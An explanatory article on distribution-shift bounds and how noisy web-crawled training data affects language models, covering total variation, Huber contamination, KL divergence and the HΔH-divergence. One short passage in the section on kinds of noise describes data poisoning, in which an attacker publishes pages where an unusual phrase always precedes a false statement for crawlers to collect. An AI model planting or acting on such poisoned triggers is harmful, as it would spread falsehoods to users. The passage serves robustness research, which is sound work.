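# Distribution-shift bounds and the robustness of machine learning models to noisy training data

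## What is a distribution shift, and what counts as noise in training data?

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on come from the same probability distribution, so that the model's error on held-out examples from the training data is a fair forecast of its error in use. A distribution shift occurs when the two distributions differ. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the example of a spam filter trained on someone's office e-mail. When the owner copies the filter to a home computer, it mistakes many private e-mails for spam because it was trained only on professional ones.

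Distribution-shift bounds are theorems that put an upper limit on how much worse a model can perform after such a shift. They are relevant to language models because the text a model trains on has a different distribution from the text it receives in use. A large language model trains on text that crawlers collect across the web, and some of that text is garbage, such as wrongly decoded pages, strings of random characters, and cookie notices repeated many times. Its users mostly type sensible sentences. Researchers can also control the size of this shift by mixing a known amount of garbage into a corpus.

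### Distribution, loss and risk

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible example. An example is usually a pair of an input x, such as an e-mail, and its label y, such as "spam" or "not spam". The source distribution generates the training data, and the target distribution generates the test data. The learning algorithm picks a model h from a hypothesis class, which is the set of predictors it can choose from. For a neural network of fixed design, that set contains the predictor given by each possible setting of the weights.

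A loss function ℓ scores one prediction. The 0–1 loss, for instance, charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model on a distribution P is its expected loss there:

R(h; P) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where the pair (x, y) comes from P.

Under the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate. Practitioners can't compute it exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they average the loss over the examples they have and call the result the empirical risk. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes ordinary training as reducing the empirical risk in the hope that the true risk also falls. More source data improves the estimate of source risk but, for a given model, doesn't change the difference between source risk and target risk.

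### Support and total variation distance

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. (For continuous data, where any single point has probability zero, the definition needs a little more care: a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability.)

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Suppose the office and home mailboxes receive four kinds of e-mail in these made-up proportions:

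| Kind of e-mail | Office (source) | Home (target) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From colleagues | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Invoices | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| From family | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| School notices | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

An event here is any group of rows. The group that separates the mailboxes best is "family or school notices", which has probability 0.1 at the office and 0.5 at home, so the TV is 0.4. A quicker way to get the same number is to add up the absolute differences in probability for each row and halve the total. The mailboxes also have mismatched supports, because school notices are in the support of the home mailbox but not in that of the office.

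TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. It ignores how similar two outcomes are. If someone alters every photograph in a collection by an invisible amount, so that no altered picture exactly matches an original, the TV between the old and new collections is 1, the same as between photographs and sheet music. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, call TV a strong distance for similar reasons, because it tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a finite sample. The simplest distribution-shift bound nonetheless uses TV.

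### What can change between training and test

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons, because a cartoon cat is still a cat. *Environment and Distribution Shift* also describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate. A classifier could separate the sick from the healthy almost perfectly on that data, but the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, and it could not rely on such large differences with real patients.

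Labels can change as well, which the textbook calls concept shift. The usual name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the same picture of a can calls for a different word in a different place. (There is also label shift, in which some labels become more common but each class looks the same as before. A disease spreads, say, and its symptoms do not change.)

Changed labels are the harder problem. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. The unlabelled test pictures show no sign of the change, but a model that classified every picture correctly now gets them all wrong. No theorem can rule this out from the inputs alone, so a bound must either assume that the labelling rule stays the same or include a separate term for how much it changed.

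Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that when target inputs lie outside the source support, the source distribution does not determine what labels they would have had there. The office mailbox never received a school notice, so we cannot say whether the correct label for school notices changed between office and home. A bound that depends on the answer can take almost any value.

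### Contamination

Covariate shift and concept shift describe which part of the example moved. Contamination describes how the training data went wrong. The standard model comes from the statistician Peter Huber. In the original 1964 paper, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) recounts, the clean data followed a normal distribution and an unknown distribution contaminated a known share of it. In general form, with C for the clean distribution, N for the noise and M for the mixture:

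M = (1 − α)C + αN

The noise rate α is the probability that a training example comes from the noise rather than the clean data. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a batch of noise is added to a clean dataset, an example picked at random from the combined dataset follows M, with α equal to the noise's share of that dataset.

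This is why a noisy corpus is a distribution shift. The model trains on M, so M is the source. But Ru and colleagues observe that the people who evaluate a language model by using it mostly supply clean text, so C is the target. The size of the shift follows in one line. Subtract C from both sides of the mixture formula and what remains is M − C = α(N − C). For every event, then, the gap between mixture and clean data is α times the gap between noise and clean data, and

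TV(M, C) = α × TV(N, C) ≤ α.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves a slightly more general version. A corpus with 5% noise is at most 0.05 away from its clean part, whatever the noise consists of.

Huber's model is fairly mild because it only adds noise. Every clean input keeps some probability under M, so a clean test input never falls outside the training support. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) compare it with harsher models in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. In one, an adversary may choose any distribution within TV α of the clean one, so it can remove clean data as well as add bad data. In the harshest, which they call strong contamination, the adversary looks at the samples first and then replaces up to a share α of them with anything. Removing data can matter a lot even when the TV distance is small. For example,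 deleting every document about a rare disease barely changes the distribution in TV, but it leaves the model with no data about that disease to learn from.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model looks like a different sort of thing from a spam filter, but its training is classification too. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 of them. The input is a prefix, meaning the text so far, and the label is the token that comes next. Given "The cat sat on the", the label might be "mat". *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) accordingly treats next-token prediction as classification over the entire vocabulary. The model gives a probability to every token, and its loss on one example is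 the negative logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p

The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that gave the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that gave it 1/20 has a loss of 3.0. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.82 nats on every token.

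Unlike the 0–1 loss, this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, which is a problem for any theorem that needs a bounded loss. Its minimum is also above zero, because a prefix usually has several reasonable continuations. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) describes the label as a set of probabilities over the tokens that follow a given context in the data, and the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect model. If four continuations are equally likely, the minimum at that point is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Like TV, the loss ignores how similar the outcomes are. When the text has "sofa", only the probability of "sofa" counts, whether the model assigned the remaining probability to "couch" or to "seventeen".

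### Kinds of noise

In the contamination model, noise is any part of the corpus that does not come from the clean target distribution, so what counts as noise depends on the target. Ru and colleagues extend their analysis of random text to multilingual models on the grounds that one language may be noise relative to another.

The simplest kind of noise is random text. It enters a corpus when a crawler encounters an anti-crawling defence or an abandoned website, or when software reads a page in the wrong character encoding, which turns "café" into "cafÃ©" and a page of Chinese into pure symbols. Some random strings are legitimate, such as the hash codes in software change logs, which look like "4f2a9c1e0d". In practice, none of this text is uniformly random. When Ru and colleagues collected gibberish pages and deliberately misread ordinary ones, a few tokens appeared far more often than the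 rest. They assume that random text and clean text have disjoint supports, meaning that no prefix occurs in both. If so, the noise never contains a wrong continuation of a clean prefix. The shift is then a covariate shift, and the noise affects the clean examples only by reducing their share of the training data.

Wrong labels, by contrast, pair ordinary inputs with incorrect outputs. A photograph of a dog may be labeled "cat", or "The capital of Australia is" may be followed by "Sydney". These examples conflict with clean examples for the same input, so the conditional distribution that the model learns from is wrong.

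Boilerplate and low-quality text, such as cookie banners, keyword-stuffed shopping pages and repeated copies of a press release, are harder to classify. They are real language, and a model can predict much of it well. Whether they count as noise depends on what the model is for. Text written by other models is also fluent and even harder to spot, for example when a website publishes a chatbot's product review as a customer's. Shumailov and colleagues, whose work Ru and colleagues summarise, introduced the term "model collapse" for what can happen when successive generations of models train on such output and rare material is lost.

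Finally, someone may plant data on purpose. An attacker could publish a few hundred pages in which an unusual phrase always precedes the same false statement, for web crawlers to collect. Diakonikolas and Kane mention such data poisoning as one reason for studying robust methods, since even a small fraction of fake data can substantially degrade a model. In the contamination formula, poisoned data and gibberish are both an N with some weight α, so TV(M, C) is at most α in either case.

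### Whole documents and scattered tokens

The location of the noise in the training data also matters. Ru and colleagues appended their random tokens to the end of the training set as one block, so a training window, the stretch of text that the model sees at once, is almost always entirely clean or entirely noise. The contamination model therefore fits well when each window is treated as one example.

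Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, scattered the noise inside documents instead. In one version, they replaced each token with a noise token with probability α, so "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The cat 9 on the mat". In the other, they inserted noise tokens between the clean ones, which might give "The cat 9 sat on the mat". They measured the loss on clean tokens only, because those reflect what a model is given at test time.

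A 5% noise rate corrupts far more windows when the noise is scattered than when it forms a separate block. With a separate block, about 95% of windows are clean. If each token instead has a 5% chance of being overwritten, a 100-token window has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of staying clean. The TV between noisy and clean windows can then be as high as 0.99 rather than 0.05. Scattered noise also acts partly like wrong labels, since a clean prefix now has a 5% chance of being followed by a meaningless token.

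The usual theorems compare one model's risk on two distributions. Somebody deciding whether to clean a corpus instead wants to compare two models on the same clean text, one trained on the noisy corpus and one on the clean corpus, as Ru and colleagues stress. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats on clean text and 10.82 on random tokens. On a mixture with 5% random tokens, its loss is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 10.82, or about 3.39 nats. Its risk differs by 0.39 nats between the two distributions even if training on the noise did it no harm.

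The first question is what the theorems guarantee about a model's error when the distance between training and test data is known. The second is whether those guarantees come close to predicting the error of a network trained on a corpus to which researchers have added a known share of noise.

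## What does a total variation bound promise about test error?

Suppose a model's loss on every example lies between 0 and B. Then its risk on the target distribution T differs from its risk on the source distribution S by at most B times the total variation distance:

|R(h; T) − R(h; S)| ≤ B × TV(S, T)

For an error rate, B is 1. The TV between the office and home mailboxes is 0.4, so a spam filter that misclassifies 5% of office mail misclassifies at most 45% of home mail. The inequality holds for any model, however it was designed or trained.

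### The proof

Write z for an example (x, y). The difference in risk is a sum over all possible examples (or an integral, for continuous data):

R(h; T) − R(h; S) = Σ ℓ(h, z) × (T(z) − S(z))

Let A be the set of examples that are more probable under T than under S. Outside A, T(z) − S(z) is zero or negative, so those terms can only lower the sum, and dropping them leaves a total at least as large. Inside A the differences are positive, so putting B in place of each loss again leaves a total at least as large. What remains is

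R(h; T) − R(h; S) ≤ B × (T(A) − S(A)).

The bracketed term is the difference between an event's probability under T and its probability under S, so by definition it is at most TV. Swapping S and T proves the same bound in the other direction.

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) subtracts the midpoint of the loss range before this step, which shows that only the width of the range matters. For example, a loss that always falls between 2 and 3 nats has an effective B of 1.

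Pairing examples gives a more intuitive argument. TV is the smallest probability with which paired draws from two distributions can differ, a fact that *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) uses for a problem in statistical physics. If we match office e-mails with home e-mails as well as possible, the two e-mails are identical in 60% of the pairs, so the filter has the same loss on both. In the other 40%, the two losses differ by at most B.

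The error rates at the office and at home usually differ by less than the bound allows. Suppose the filter gets 2% of colleagues' messages wrong, 10% of invoices, 30% of family mail and 50% of school notices. Its error rate is then 7.2% at the office and 22.4% at home, a difference of about 15 percentage points, where the bound allows 40.

### When the labels change too

The TV in this proof compares whole examples, labels included. Often people have plenty of inputs from the target but no labels for them, so it helps to separate the two. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did this for classification with two labels. Let f_S and f_T be the correct labelling rules in the source and the target. Their first theorem is

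target error ≤ source error + d₁ + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|)

where d₁ measures the distance between the input distributions alone. The last term is the share of inputs on which the two rules disagree, counted on source inputs or on target inputs, whichever gives the smaller number.

The proof uses an intermediate case in which the inputs come from the source but the target's rule determines the correct labels. Switching from the source's rule to the target's changes the error by at most the share of source inputs on which the two rules disagree. Switching from source inputs to target inputs then changes it by at most the distance between the input distributions. The inputs can also be switched first, in which case the disagreement is measured on target inputs, so the theorem can use the smaller of the two shares.

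Suppose all family mail is labeled spam at the office but not at home. The two labeling rules disagree on 10% of office mail and 30% of home mail, so the extra term is 0.1. A filter with 5% error at the office then has at most 5 + 40 + 10 = 55% error at home.

That sum counts TV once, but Ben-David and colleagues define d₁ as *twice* the largest difference in probability. For the mailboxes, d₁ is 0.8, and the limit becomes 95%. The theorem holds without the doubling, as Feng and Tian (2024) prove in *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses both conventions, with a factor of ½ in its table of distances but not in its text. Anyone combining a distance from one publication with a theorem from another should check which convention each uses.

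Some evidence suggests that a guarantee that leaves out the labelling term becomes less reliable as the labelling rule changes. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, computed upper limits on target error that should hold 95% of the time if only the inputs shift. They tested these limits on six real shifts, one between earlier and later calls in a bank's marketing campaign and five between the populations of US states. In three cases, the share of positive labels was the same in source and target, and the limit held in every run. In the other three, the share differed by 0.06, 0.14 and 0.42, and the limit held in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs. The limit failed more often as the difference grew, but six cases are few, and the share of positive labels is only a rough sign of a changed labelling rule because it can also change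 when the inputs do.

### Why nobody can improve the bound in general

The proof loosens the bound in two steps, by dropping the terms outside A and by raising the losses inside A to B. If a model has zero loss outside A and the maximum loss B inside it, neither step changes anything, and the difference in risk is exactly B × TV. In the mailbox example, A consists of family mail and school notices. A filter that misclassifies all of those and nothing else has 10% error at the office and 50% at home.

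*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) defines total variation (TV) as the largest difference in a function's average value between two distributions, over all functions whose highest and lowest values are at most 1 apart. A loss between 0 and 1 is one such function, so the bound on test error follows directly from this definition. Because TV is the largest such difference, any better bound needs extra information, either about which errors the model can make or about where the shift occurred.

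Such information can help enormously. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, prove that the largest difference in error over *all* binary classifiers equals TV up to a constant factor, and then give an example in which the plausible classifiers come nowhere near it. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the correct label depends only on the sign. The source puts 10% of its probability on the negative numbers and the target puts 90% there, so the TV is 0.8. Now take a classifier that splits the line at 0.01 instead of 0. It errs only on the sliver between the two, which holds 0.9% of the source and 0.1% of the target. The error rates differ by 0.8 percentage points, where TV permits 80. (Distances restricted to a hypothesis class exploit exactly this.)

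### What the bound gives for a noisy corpus

Since TV(M, C) is at most α, any given model's risk on the noisy mixture M differs from its risk on the clean distribution C by at most αB.

Deciding whether to clean the corpus means comparing two models instead. Let h_M be the model in the hypothesis class with the lowest risk on the mixture and h_C the one with the lowest risk on clean data. The excess risk of h_M is R(h_M; C) − R(h_C; C), the price on clean data of having trained on the mixture. Three steps limit it:

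1. R(h_M; C) ≤ R(h_M; M) + αB, by the TV bound.
2. R(h_M; M) ≤ R(h_C; M), because no model in the class has lower risk on M than h_M.
3. R(h_C; M) ≤ R(h_C; C) + αB, by the TV bound again.

Together they give an excess risk of at most 2αB. Xu proves this doubling for optimal decision rules under any pair of distributions. Feng and Tian's version also covers training on a finite sample of n examples, which adds a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The TV term does not depend on n, so under this bound, collecting ten times as much text at the same noise rate does not reduce the maximum possible damage from the noise.

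The argument above used the TV bound twice and ignored how the mixture came about. Since M is (1 − α)C + αN, the risk on it splits in the same way:

R(h; M) = (1 − α) R(h; C) + α R(h; N)

Write this out for h_M and for h_C, use the fact that h_M has the lower total, and collect the clean terms on one side:

(1 − α) × [R(h_M; C) − R(h_C; C)] ≤ α × [R(h_C; N) − R(h_M; N)]

The bracket on the right is h_M's gain on the noise, which is at most B. Dividing both sides by 1 − α shows that the excess risk is at most αB/(1 − α).

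With α = 0.1 and an error rate as the loss, the first bound is 0.2 and the sharper one is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. If the best clean model has 5% error, the model trained on the mixture has at most 25% error under the first bound and at most about 16% under the second.

| Noise rate α | 2α | α/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.429 |
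| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

For small α the sharper bound is about half the other. The two meet at α = 0.5, where both are vacuous.

The sharper bound is also the best possible when the learner has too few classifiers to choose from. Suppose it has only two, F and G. F is perfect on clean data and always wrong on noise, so with 10% noise its error on the mixture is 10%. G is always right on noise and wrong on 11% of clean data, so its error on the mixture is 0.9 × 11%, or 9.9%. The learner picks G because its error on the mixture is lower, even though its error on clean data is 11%.

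The weaker bound is still useful because it covers shifts that remove clean data as well as those that add bad data. Suppose G is wrong on 20% of clean examples and F on none. An adversary replaces half of the examples G gets wrong with examples that G gets right and F gets wrong. The TV is 0.1, and both classifiers now have 10% error on the training distribution. The learner could therefore choose G, which has an excess risk of 0.2, the full 2αB.

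Real training doesn't find the exact minimum either. If the trained model's risk on the mixture is ε above the minimum, the same algebra adds ε/(1 − α) to the sharper bound.

### The log loss has no maximum

These bounds require a finite B, but the next-token loss has no maximum. One can impose a maximum by multiplying each of the model's probabilities by 0.99 and sharing the remaining 0.01 equally among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least 0.01/50,000, so the loss never exceeds 15.4 nats, and the change raises the loss on any token by at most 0.01 nats. With B = 15.4 and 10% noise, the sharper bound on the excess loss is 1.7 nats per token and the weaker one is 3.1. An excess of 1.7 nats means that the model typically gives the right token less than a fifth of the probability it could have given.

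These figures depend on how much uniform guessing we mix in, and nothing in the problem determines that amount. Mixing in one part in a million instead of one in a hundred raises B to 24.6 and the sharper bound to 2.7 nats, although the model hardly changes.

### Nobody can measure TV from samples in general

Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons for seeking an alternative to their first theorem. Total variation covers every possible event, including those unrelated to the classifier's errors, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

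If we take two samples of a thousand photographs from the same camera, no two files will be identical. The event "this photograph is in the first sample" therefore has a frequency of 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second. This makes the TV distance between the samples 1, even though both came from the same distribution and the true distance is 0. Counting works for four kinds of e-mail because each kind appears many times, but long documents almost never repeat.

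The labelling term is no easier to estimate, since it depends on target labels that nobody has. Redko and colleagues mark most of the domain-adaptation bounds in their table as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

Contamination is an exception, because an upper limit on TV requires only α. Researchers who add the noise themselves already know α. For a crawled corpus, they can estimate it by reading a random sample of documents and counting the garbage. If 50 out of 1,000 are garbage, α is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. This estimate relies on people recognising noise, which works for wrongly decoded pages but much less well for fluent text from another model.

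### Tokens or documents?

A noise rate of 1% can correspond to very different total variation (TV) distances. Suppose someone replaces 1% of the documents in a corpus with garbage. If each document is one example, the TV distance is at most 0.01, and the sharper bound limits the excess risk to about 0.0101B.

If the garbage is instead scattered so that each token independently has a 1% chance of corruption, a sequence of 1,024 tokens stays clean with probability 0.99^1024, or about 0.003%. If clean text never contains the corrupted sequences, the TV between noisy and clean sequences is about 0.99997. The bound is then vacuous, although the number of bad tokens is the same as before.

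The bound is still weak if we treat each next-token prediction as its own example. The label has only a 1% chance of corruption, but the input is the whole prefix. Averaged over the 1,024 positions, the prefix and the next token are both clean in only about 9.7% of cases, so the TV can still be as high as 0.90.

No general formula converts the total variation (TV) distance per token into the distance per sequence, even when the tokens are independent. According to *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026), TV "does not tensorise, even approximately". The distance between sequences is at most the sum of the distances between tokens and at least the largest of them. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, raised the lower limit to a constant times the square root of the sum of their squares. For 1,024 tokens at 0.01 each, that square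 root is 0.32, while the sum is 10.24, which is useless as an upper limit because TV never exceeds 1. Kontorovich also showed that in the worst case the upper and lower limits must differ by a factor that grows like the square root of the length.

The same per-token TV can lead to very different distances over a whole sequence. One toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time have a TV of 0.01. Over 1,024 tosses, the TV grows to only about 0.25, because a few extra heads are easy to mistake for luck. If each token instead has a 1% chance of being replaced with recognisable garbage, the per-token TV is also 0.01, but over 1,024 tokens it rises to nearly 1, because a single bad token is enough to identify the sequence as corrupted.

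### From KL divergence to TV

Language-model losses come in nats, and so does a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = E[ln(P(z)/Q(z))], where z comes from P.

It is the average extra log loss of someone who predicts data from P with the probabilities in Q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, has no maximum, and changes if P and Q swap places. Pinsker's inequality connects it to TV:

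TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore means that TV is at most 0.1, and the difference in risk is at most B√(KL/2). Xu uses this form because KL splits into one part for the shift in inputs and another for the shift in labels given the inputs.

Unlike TV, KL also adds up over independent draws. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives the resulting upper bound on TV for n draws, √(n × KL/2). The two coins have a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats per toss and 0.205 over 1,024 tosses, so Pinsker's inequality limits the TV to 0.32. The true value is about 0.25.

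At a KL divergence of 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ 1, which is always true. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a bound below 1 for any finite divergence. *On f-Divergences* (2018) reports that the two bounds are equal at 1.594 nats, and Pinsker's is tighter below that.

A KL bound can hold even when the loss has no maximum. Xu shows that if the loss on source data has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the target risk exceeds the source risk by at most σ√(2 KL(T‖S)). For a loss between 0 and B, setting σ = B/2 gives the same bound as Pinsker's inequality.

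For a noisy corpus, though, going through KL gives a looser bound on TV. The mixture gives every clean example at least 1 − α times its clean probability, so KL(C‖M) is at most −ln(1 − α). At 10% noise that is 0.105 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds TV by 0.23, while the mixture formula gives a bound of 0.1 directly. The reverse divergence, KL(M‖C), is infinite if the noise contains any string that never occurs in clean text.

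## Can a distance fitted to the model give a tighter bound?

Changing a message's wording without changing its length doesn't affect the output of a spam filter that looks only at length, but it still adds to the TV. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this with a distance that compares the source and target distributions only on sets of inputs where two members of the hypothesis class disagree.

### The HΔH-divergence

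Call the hypothesis class H, and let h and h′ be any two classifiers in it. The HΔH-divergence is

d(S, T) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |P_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − P_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

where P_S and P_T are probabilities under the source and the target inputs. (The Δ stands for "symmetric difference", the set of inputs that exactly one of the two classifiers labels positive.) Half the divergence can never exceed the TV between the inputs, because TV takes the same maximum over all events. The bound is

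R(h; T) ≤ R(h; S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where λ is the joint error, the smallest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

An error is a disagreement with the correct labels, which nobody has for the target. The proof gets around this by using h*, the classifier that achieves λ, as a stand-in for them:

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the share of target inputs on which they disagree.
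2. That share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree, plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of the divergence.
3. Wherever they disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong. So the source share is at most h's source error plus h*'s source error.

Adding these up gives the bound, with h*'s two errors making up λ.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) contains an example in which fitting the distance to the model helps as much as possible. The example uses a fine grid of points numbered from 1 to 2,000. The source distribution is uniform over the even points, and the target distribution is uniform over the odd ones. They have no point in common, so the TV is 1 and the TV bound is vacuous.

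Now let H contain only threshold classifiers, which label everything below some cut-off positive and everything else negative. Two of them disagree only on the points between their cut-offs. In any run of consecutive points, the numbers of even and odd points differ by at most one, so the run's probability differs by at most 0.001 between source and target, and half the divergence is 0.001. If the correct label is positive for points 1 to 1,000 and negative for the rest, one threshold is perfect on both distributions and λ is 0. A threshold with 2% source error then has at most 2.1% target error.

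Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues pool unlabelled inputs from both distributions, mark each with its origin, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Suppose the best classifier in H misclassifies 20% of the source inputs and 30% of the target inputs. The set of inputs it classifies as target then has probability 0.7 under the target and 0.2 under the source, a difference of 0.5. The difference would be 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. Unlike an estimate of TV, this estimate becomes reliable with enough samples if H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

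The estimate can still be too low. It uses sets that a single classifier picks out, and pairs of classifiers may pick out sets with a larger difference. Training may also miss the best classifier, since finding it is intractable even for linear classifiers. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the divergence, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a lower limit. Still, when they trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of other products and tested them on clothing reviews, the product types that were further from clothing by this estimate gave higher test error.

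### The term that nobody can see

If only the labels on the earlier grid change, so that every source point is negative and every target point is positive, the divergence is still 0.001. A classifier that always answers "negative" then has no source error and 100% target error. The bound still holds because λ rises to 0.999. The best threshold gets point 1 right, but every further point it corrects adds one error elsewhere. The source error (0), the divergence (0.001) and λ (0.999) add up to exactly 1, which equals the target error.

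Someone with source labels and unlabelled target inputs cannot distinguish this case from one in which the target points are all negative too. Whatever classifier they choose, its target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so it has at least 50% error in one of them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about every learning algorithm. Assuming covariate shift doesn't rule out either case, because no point occurs in both distributions and so no point has two different labels. They also prove the converse, that a small λ isn't enough if the divergence is large.

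So λ has to be assumed. For the product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues thought it negligible because words of praise are positive in any product category. They also pointed out that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ would have no need to adapt a source classifier.

The λ term adds to the bound even when there is no shift. If source and target are identical and the best classifier has 10% error, λ is 20% and the bound on that classifier's target error is 30%. This is a serious problem for language models because text is hard to predict. If the best available model's top guess is wrong for half of all tokens, λ is 100% and the bound is vacuous even without added noise.

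Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, reduce this overcounting. Their bound adds four terms:

- the target error of the best target classifier
- the share of source inputs on which h disagrees with the best source classifier
- the distance between the inputs, which is half the HΔH-divergence for an error rate
- the share of source inputs on which the best source classifier and the best target classifier disagree.

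In the example without a shift, the last three terms are zero and the limit is 10%. But neither bound is always smaller, and this bound's first and last terms still depend on target labels.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, changes the training goal instead. The learner usually looks for a classifier with low source error. Here it looks for an h that, for every f in the class, disagrees with f on target inputs no more often than f is wrong on the source, up to a small tolerance. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with h* on the target plus h*'s target error. Because that disagreement is at most h*'s source error plus the tolerance, the target error of h is at most λ plus the tolerance. The learner can achieve this goal with ordinary source data, with a tolerance equal to a version of the divergence plus an arbitrarily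 small amount. The new bound keeps λ but has no separate source-error term, which lowers the limit in the example from 30% to 20%.

### Losses other than the error rate

The HΔH-divergence counts how often two models disagree, which suits classifiers but not a model that predicts house prices. Mansour and colleagues replace the count with an average loss. Their discrepancy distance is the largest difference between the expected loss ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) on the source and on the target, over all pairs h and h′ in the class.

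Suppose the loss is squared error, the models are lines through the origin, h(x) = wx, and the correct values lie on such a line with slope w*. A model's expected loss is then (w − w*)² times the average of x². Let half the source inputs be −1 and half be +1, and let the target inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The TV is 1, but the average of x² is 1 under both distributions, so the discrepancy is 0 and every model has the same risk on both.

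The general version of the theorem requires a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two predictions is never more than the sum of their losses to any third prediction. The squared loss breaks the second condition, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. (The example above doesn't need this condition because the correct line belongs to the class.) The next-token loss compares a set of probabilities with a single token, so it isn't symmetric, and the theorem doesn't cover it either.

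### Rich hypothesis classes

The bound on the grid was tighter because the hypothesis class was very limited. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) describe the two extremes in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. If the class contains only the two constant classifiers, the distance between any two distributions is 0. If it contains every classifier, the distance is TV again. On the grid, a class that can label each point separately has two members that agree on all even points and disagree on all odd ones, so half the divergence is 1.

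Large neural networks are much closer to the second extreme, and for a noisy corpus this removes most of the gain. The mixture formula gives

½ d(M, C) = α × ½ d(N, C)

so the fitted distance beats the TV limit of α only if the models in the class treat noise and clean text alike. Two networks that agree on clean sentences but continue a string of gibberish differently are enough to push ½ d(N, C) towards 1. A class of large language models surely contains such a pair. The bound then allows a difference of about α, just as TV does, and λ comes on top.

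This pessimism comes partly from taking the maximum over all pairs. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) criticises class-based bounds for describing the worst member of the class. After training, however, one member of the pair is known. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) hold the trained model fixed and search for a "critic", a second model that agrees with it on source inputs and disagrees with it on target inputs as often as possible. The trained model's target error equals its source error plus the increase, from source to target, in its rate of disagreement with the correct labels. If its rate of disagreement with the critic increases by at least as much, adding that larger or equal increase to the source error gives a valid upper bound on the target error, with no λ.

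That condition replaces λ with another assumption, that moving from source to target data raises the model's disagreement with the correct labels no more than its disagreement with the worst critic. This is fairly plausible, since the labels were not chosen in response to the model, but nobody can check it without target labels. The search for the worst critic can also fail. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that the losses earlier work used to train critics can miss the true maximum even with unlimited data. Their replacement loss found a larger maximum in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Since a weaker critic gives a lower limit, some of the earlier limits were too low.

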